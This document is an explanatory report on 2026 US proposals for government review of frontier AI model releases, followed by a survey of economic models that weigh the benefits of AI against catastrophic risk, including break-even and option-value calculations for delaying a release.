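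Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

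The 1938 drug law had the same kind of default until Congress abolished it in 1962. A time limit is a crude way to account for benefit, because it caps the public's wait at 60 days whether the model is a minor update or the first that can design a working virus. Its effect also depends on staffing. If six developers each made a substantial modification every month, the NSA would receive 72 models a year and, at 60 days each, have about 12 under review at any time. If it fell behind, the most dangerous model in the queue could go on sale by default. Exempting models that reviewers have already flagged as dangerous would fix this and keep the time limit for the rest.

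Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a published framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies valued at $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for a charter. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years. They would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

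Of the four, this comes closest to approval regulation, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compared it with the rules for banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. But a company would only have to prove that a high-risk system was safe. When a company's charter came up for renewal, Congress could ask what good the company does, though the framework as reported does not require this. Even then, Congress would be judging a whole company once a decade, which reveals little about whether a particular model is worth its risks.

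### Criticism from opposite directions

The Cato Institute calls the government's approach a "licensing system in disguise". It dislikes the FDA's approval process and does not want one for AI, but it considers the events of June worse in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds under a law that limits its powers, and it gives public reasons for its decisions and allows appeals. Nobody outside the negotiations knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe enough three weeks later. The institute also fears that officials could use such a system to punish companies they dislike, a danger it considers greater for a product that produces speech. It wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks.

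Cato's claim that there was no recourse at all goes too far, since a customer did sue. But the government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which probably left the court with little to decide. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release also has a strong reason to negotiate rather than sue.

Just Security published the opposite complaint soon after Trump signed the order, before the suspension. The article argues that review should be mandatory, because a voluntary system can't constrain a developer that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating. It accepts that drug approval is a poor template for regulating AI in general but makes an exception for cybersecurity, where a tester can establish whether a model finds and exploits a flaw. In its view, the NSA's benchmark provides the measurable threshold that a mandatory system needs.

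That would settle which models the government should review, but not which ones it should let through. Nobody in the Fable 5 dispute doubted that the underlying model was very good at hacking. The disagreement was about how well the safeguards worked, how much help attackers could already get elsewhere, and whether the remaining risk justified taking the model from everyone. A benchmark score resolves none of those disagreements. The tests are also classified, so Cato's objection to secret standards would apply to a mandatory system that relied on them alone.

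A law could require review, as Just Security wants, and also require officials to publish their reasons and hear appeals, as Cato wants. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Officials who had to publish their reasons would at least need to explain why the risk they saw justified the loss to users.

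### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. As of 1 December none of the proposals had become law, and any bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

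Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The earlier discussion draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Lau and colleagues also report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Like the earlier bills, these plans focus on risk.

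President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and in June he signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need votes from about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to make review compulsory against his wishes.

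## How economists have calculated the trade between AI's benefits and catastrophe

When the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, nobody published an estimate of what users lost or how much risk the suspension removed. Economists have put numbers on both the benefits and the risk of AI as a whole. They estimate the benefits from surveys but have to assume the chance of catastrophe, so their calculations are mainly useful for showing which assumptions determine the result.

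### What people would want in return for giving up chatbots

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of what users gain. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson therefore estimated consumer surplus, the measure Peltzman used for drugs. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their finding that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while the main developers' US revenue from it was roughly $7 billion. Collis got the $97 billion by multiplying 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month, then by 12.

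The monthly value comes from a choice experiment that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues repeated in March 2026 with 2,000 American users (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value, which came to $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The latest update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

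Users' valuations were very uneven. The median user in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12 per cent turned down even $500. The calculation counts each of that 12 per cent at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them probably value AI at far more than $500. Others may not have taken the offer seriously, because people often give different answers when no money will change hands. Nearly half the average therefore depends on answers that are hard to check.

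Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out companies' profits and effects on other people, such as faster scientific discovery or lost expertise. They count only users aged 18 to 64, and respondents may have forgotten about AI built into search engines and other services. The most important limit for a decision about a single release is that the survey compares having every AI tool with having none. Withholding one new model would therefore cost consumers only a fraction of $172 billion.

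### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. If people use it for *T* years and it makes the economy grow at a rate *g*, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). The AI also has a chance δ of ending humanity in each year of use, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). A planner chooses *T* to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the wellbeing a person gets from consumption *c*. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever.

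In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by *g* but kills everyone with probability δ. Jones defines *v*(*c*) as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is roughly 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, another year of AI brings a gain of 10 per cent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent, so a planner goes ahead. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and the planner shuts the AI down immediately.

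If the planner goes ahead, *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. The planner stops when *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10 when the yearly risk is 1 per cent. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit.

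| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ equal to 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year of life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. Jones notes that economists mostly use a γ of 1 or more, and he finds the results for γ equal to 1 unappealing. He also writes that his two values for the yearly risk are "completely made up".

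In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. This version starts from ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and a yearly death rate of 1 per cent.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
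| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1 per cent in the middle row is based on the gain from moving from 6 to the maximum of 7, which is one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum anyway, and in Jones's calculation this accounts for half the gain. The other half is one fourteenth, or 7.1 per cent, so even infinite wealth would not justify a greater risk of extinction.

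Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, and the planner is weighing lives against lives. The acceptable risk then rises from a few per cent to more than a quarter. Whether AI will lengthen lives that much is an empirical question, and a government that accepted a one-in-four risk on those grounds would be relying on medical advances that haven't happened.

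Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. His planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equally bad, although many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse because extinction also prevents all future generations. Jones also leaves out disagreement between people. Someone poor gains more from extra consumption and may reasonably accept a gamble that someone rich would refuse, but an AI catastrophe would also harm those who had refused.

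By the same reasoning, a release that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1 per cent would justify an extinction risk of at most about 0.1 per cent divided by 6, or 1 in 6,000. A regulator who delays a model for six months gives up much less than a permanent gain, so the risk worth accepting to avoid the delay is much lower.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person ($85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk and led the United States to give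 up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response.

The share of income worth spending on AI safety depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and this would happen after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

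Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend on safety research averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. The average depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is weaker evidence than the number of runs might suggest. Still, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that conclusion is hard to avoid if the risk is near 1 per cent and money can reduce it.

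*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends a standard economic model of mortality to extinction, treating the chance of extinction as a reason to discount the future. In this model, people who think humanity is likely to die out from other causes anyway have less reason to pay to prevent extinction.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument about longer lives and reaches conclusions that favour speed much more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when launching AI that greatly exceeds human abilities would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would let medicine keep everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, a launch increases life expectancy unless its chance of killing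 everyone is above 97 per cent.

That result depends mostly on the assumption about medicine. If the launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also leaves the analysis of people not yet born for later work, though on many moral views their loss would be the greatest harm of extinction. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

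The treatment of delay in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is more useful for regulators. If people have 40 years left to live on average, each year of delay carries about a 1-in-40 chance that they die before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points a year or more. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research removes half of it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the starting risk is 1 per cent, even fast progress can't remove two percentage points, so the best choice is to launch immediately. The calculation counts only people alive today, and a planner who also cared about future generations would wait longer.

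### A break-even calculation for one release

A regulator usually has to answer a narrower question, whether a company may release a model now or must wait. In an illustrative case, a new model would add $100 billion a year in benefit over existing models, and a six-month delay would let its developer remove all of its marginal risk. A catastrophe in this case would kill 10 million people, and the regulator values each life at $10 million.

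Waiting costs half a year's benefit, or $50 billion. The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which the expected harm of releasing now equals the benefit. Here it is $50 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 1 in 2,000. If the chance is higher, the regulator should order the delay. The results below come from changing one input at a time by a factor of ten.

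| Input | Starting value | Break-even if ten times smaller | Break-even if ten times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra benefit per year | $100 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Length of delay | 6 months | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Deaths | 10 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

If all four inputs are wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that favours caution, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 20 million. If all four are wrong by the same factor in the other direction, immediate release is the better choice even if the catastrophe is certain. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, and the other inputs keep their starting values, the break-even probability is about 1 in 1.6 million.

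The regulator could narrow some of these ranges. The survey of American users suggests that $100 billion is high for the consumer benefit of one new model. If the model made chatbots 10 per cent more valuable to those users, they would gain about $17 billion a year and the break-even probability would be about 1 in 12,000, though this leaves out the benefit to businesses and people in other countries. The regulator should also ask what the developer would do during a six-month delay. If the extra work removed only a tenth of the added risk, then even with the $100 billion estimate, the delay would be worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 200.

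The value of a life is harder to estimate. Agencies derive it from small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million by this method, but may not be able to pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Multiplying $10 million by the number of people alive gives $82 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. The 1 in 1.6 million figure is better read as showing how small a chance of extinction could matter than as a precise limit.

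Unlikely benefits can affect the calculation as much as unlikely harms. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. If the delay had a 1-in-1,000 chance of postponing by six months a medical revolution that would prevent all those deaths, the expected loss would be 31,000 lives, worth $310 billion at $10 million each. That is six times the benefit in the original calculation, and adding it would raise the break-even probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 280. A developer who made this argument should have to explain why medical researchers couldn't use the model during the delay, as selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview before the public could.

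### Why testing cannot settle the probability

Knowing the break-even probability doesn't help a regulator much unless the regulator can tell whether the actual probability is above or below it. By the rule of three, showing that a probability is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1.6 million takes nearly 5 million. Here a trial would mean releasing the model into a world with real attackers and waiting to see what they did, so even one trial would involve taking the risk it was supposed to measure.

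Developers can test individual steps, such as how often their safeguards stop a skilled tester, but they have to guess how many groups would attempt an attack and how often an attempt would succeed. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic multiplied such guesses and got a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each well-resourced group, a range that includes the break-even figure of 1 in 2,000. In the dispute over bird flu research, the estimates differed by a factor of millions.

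Safety tests can change a regulator's mind, but her conclusion also depends on how likely she thought a catastrophe was before the tests. Suppose a model that would cause a catastrophe passes a set of tests 20 per cent of the time, and a harmless one passes 95 per cent of the time. A regulator who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 should lower it to about 1 in 4,700 after a pass and allow the release. A colleague who started at 1 in 100 should lower it to about 1 in 470 and refuse. Both have interpreted the result correctly, but they disagree because their starting estimates differ. Those estimates may rest on history, expert opinion or a theory of how AI systems fail, and no test of the model itself can replace them.

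### Weitzman, Nordhaus and Sunstein on the worst case

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from some dangers may have no definite value. Whether it does depends on how quickly the probability of an outcome falls as the outcome gets worse. For example, an event that kills a million people might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each event ten times as large might be ten times less likely. Every size of event then adds 1,000 expected deaths, so the total depends on how far up the scale the analyst keeps counting. Probabilities that fall this slowly form a fat tail. If each event ten times as large were instead 100 times less likely, the next two sizes would add 100 and 10 expected deaths, and the analyst could ignore the largest events.

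Weitzman showed that fat tails arise when people learn about a danger from limited data, because they remain unsure how extreme the outcomes can be. He combined this with the kind of wellbeing function Jones uses, in which an extra dollar is worth more as people get poorer. With γ equal to 2, people reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption would value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as people do now. If, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises, the expected gain from protection is infinite, and an analyst would have to advise society to spend almost everything on it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He didn't think society should follow that advice, but he concluded that any finite answer would depend heavily on how the analyst limited the worst case.

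William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. One is that people would pay any price to avoid the smallest chance of losing everything, and people do not behave that way. On Weitzman's assumptions, Nordhaus argued, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He also ran his climate model with extreme inputs and found that disaster required several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence came in.

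Nordhaus seems right that the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is not infinite. Jones avoids an infinite loss by giving each death a fixed value, and the deaths in the break-even calculation can't exceed the population. But Weitzman's practical warning still applies, because raising the death toll from 10 million to everyone alive made the break-even probability about 800 times smaller. Nordhaus's confidence that governments can correct their course also applies better to climate change than to AI, because nobody can recall open weights, and a released virus could spread before anyone connected it with a model.

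Under the maximin rule, a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, argues that this is generally a terrible rule for regulators, since almost any activity could end in disaster and preventing every disaster would make people worse off. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst case is truly catastrophic and officials either can't assign probabilities at all or face a probability distribution with a fat tail. He is more hesitant if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive or would mean giving up the chance of an enormous benefit, which he calls a "miracle".

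In the example, the worst result of releasing the model is 10 million deaths, while the worst result of waiting appears to be the loss of $50 billion. That loss is small compared with the deaths, so Sunstein's conditions favour waiting. The case for waiting would be much weaker if the regulator wanted to ban the model permanently, or if the delay left hospitals unable to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The worst case of waiting would then also be catastrophic, and maximin would not clearly favour either option.

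### The value of waiting for evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the developer uses the delay to make the model safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile if it only helps the regulator learn whether the model is dangerous. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of natural land as their example. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more, being able to decide later has a value that a simple comparison of the dam's expected costs and benefits leaves out.

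In a new illustrative example, an AI model will produce benefits worth $100 billion a year for two years before a better one replaces it, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause the same $100 trillion catastrophe as before. Immediate release has benefits of $200 billion and an expected harm of $100 billion, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test by $100 billion. Waiting six months would lose $50 billion of the benefits.

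| Situation | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can undo the release, and tests will reveal whether the model is dangerous | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| Nobody can undo the release, and tests will reveal nothing | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| The developer can withdraw a dangerous model after 1% of the harm, and tests will reveal whether it is dangerous | $199 billion | $150 billion |

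In the first row, releasing the model is better than never releasing it, but waiting is better still. In the second, waiting would give up $50 billion and teach the regulator nothing. In the third, the company can learn from the release itself and stop in time, so waiting isn't worth its cost. A regulator who asks only whether the benefits of release exceed the risks would approve the model in all three cases, which in the first is $50 billion worse than waiting.

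Real tests would miss some dangerous models. If nobody can undo the release, waiting in this example is worthwhile when the tests would catch more than half of them. The results must also be able to change the decision. If the company will release the model regardless, the second row applies however good the tests are. Bostrom, who models a launch policy that responds to a series of safety tests, makes the same point about decision-makers' willingness to act on the results. In his model, launching earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures works better than fixing a date in advance. Jones (2025) cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's finding that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible.

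Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or governments might exempt military work, which would get less public scrutiny. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. These risks are greater for a worldwide pause than for a six-month delay to one model, but a regulator who covers only some developers should still expect a rival to release something similar during the delay.

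Economists have begun to include such limits in their models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that rivals can't catch up. Gan uses a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The regulator can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and might not manage it even then. Nobody has measured that productivity. In one plan that Gan tests, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its normal development path late while still putting any spare computing power into safety research. Even if that research were only just productive enough for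 the plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have got over five years. Gan deliberately doesn't convert the two into one unit, which leaves the regulator to decide whether the lower risk is worth the loss.

Releases of open weights come closest to the first row of the table. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of such releases, subtracts a yearly cost for delay and separately counts the defenders who get access during the wait. If early access gave trusted users half of the example model's benefit during the six months without adding to the risk, waiting would cost $25 billion instead of $50 billion, and it would be worthwhile if the tests caught more than a quarter of dangerous models.
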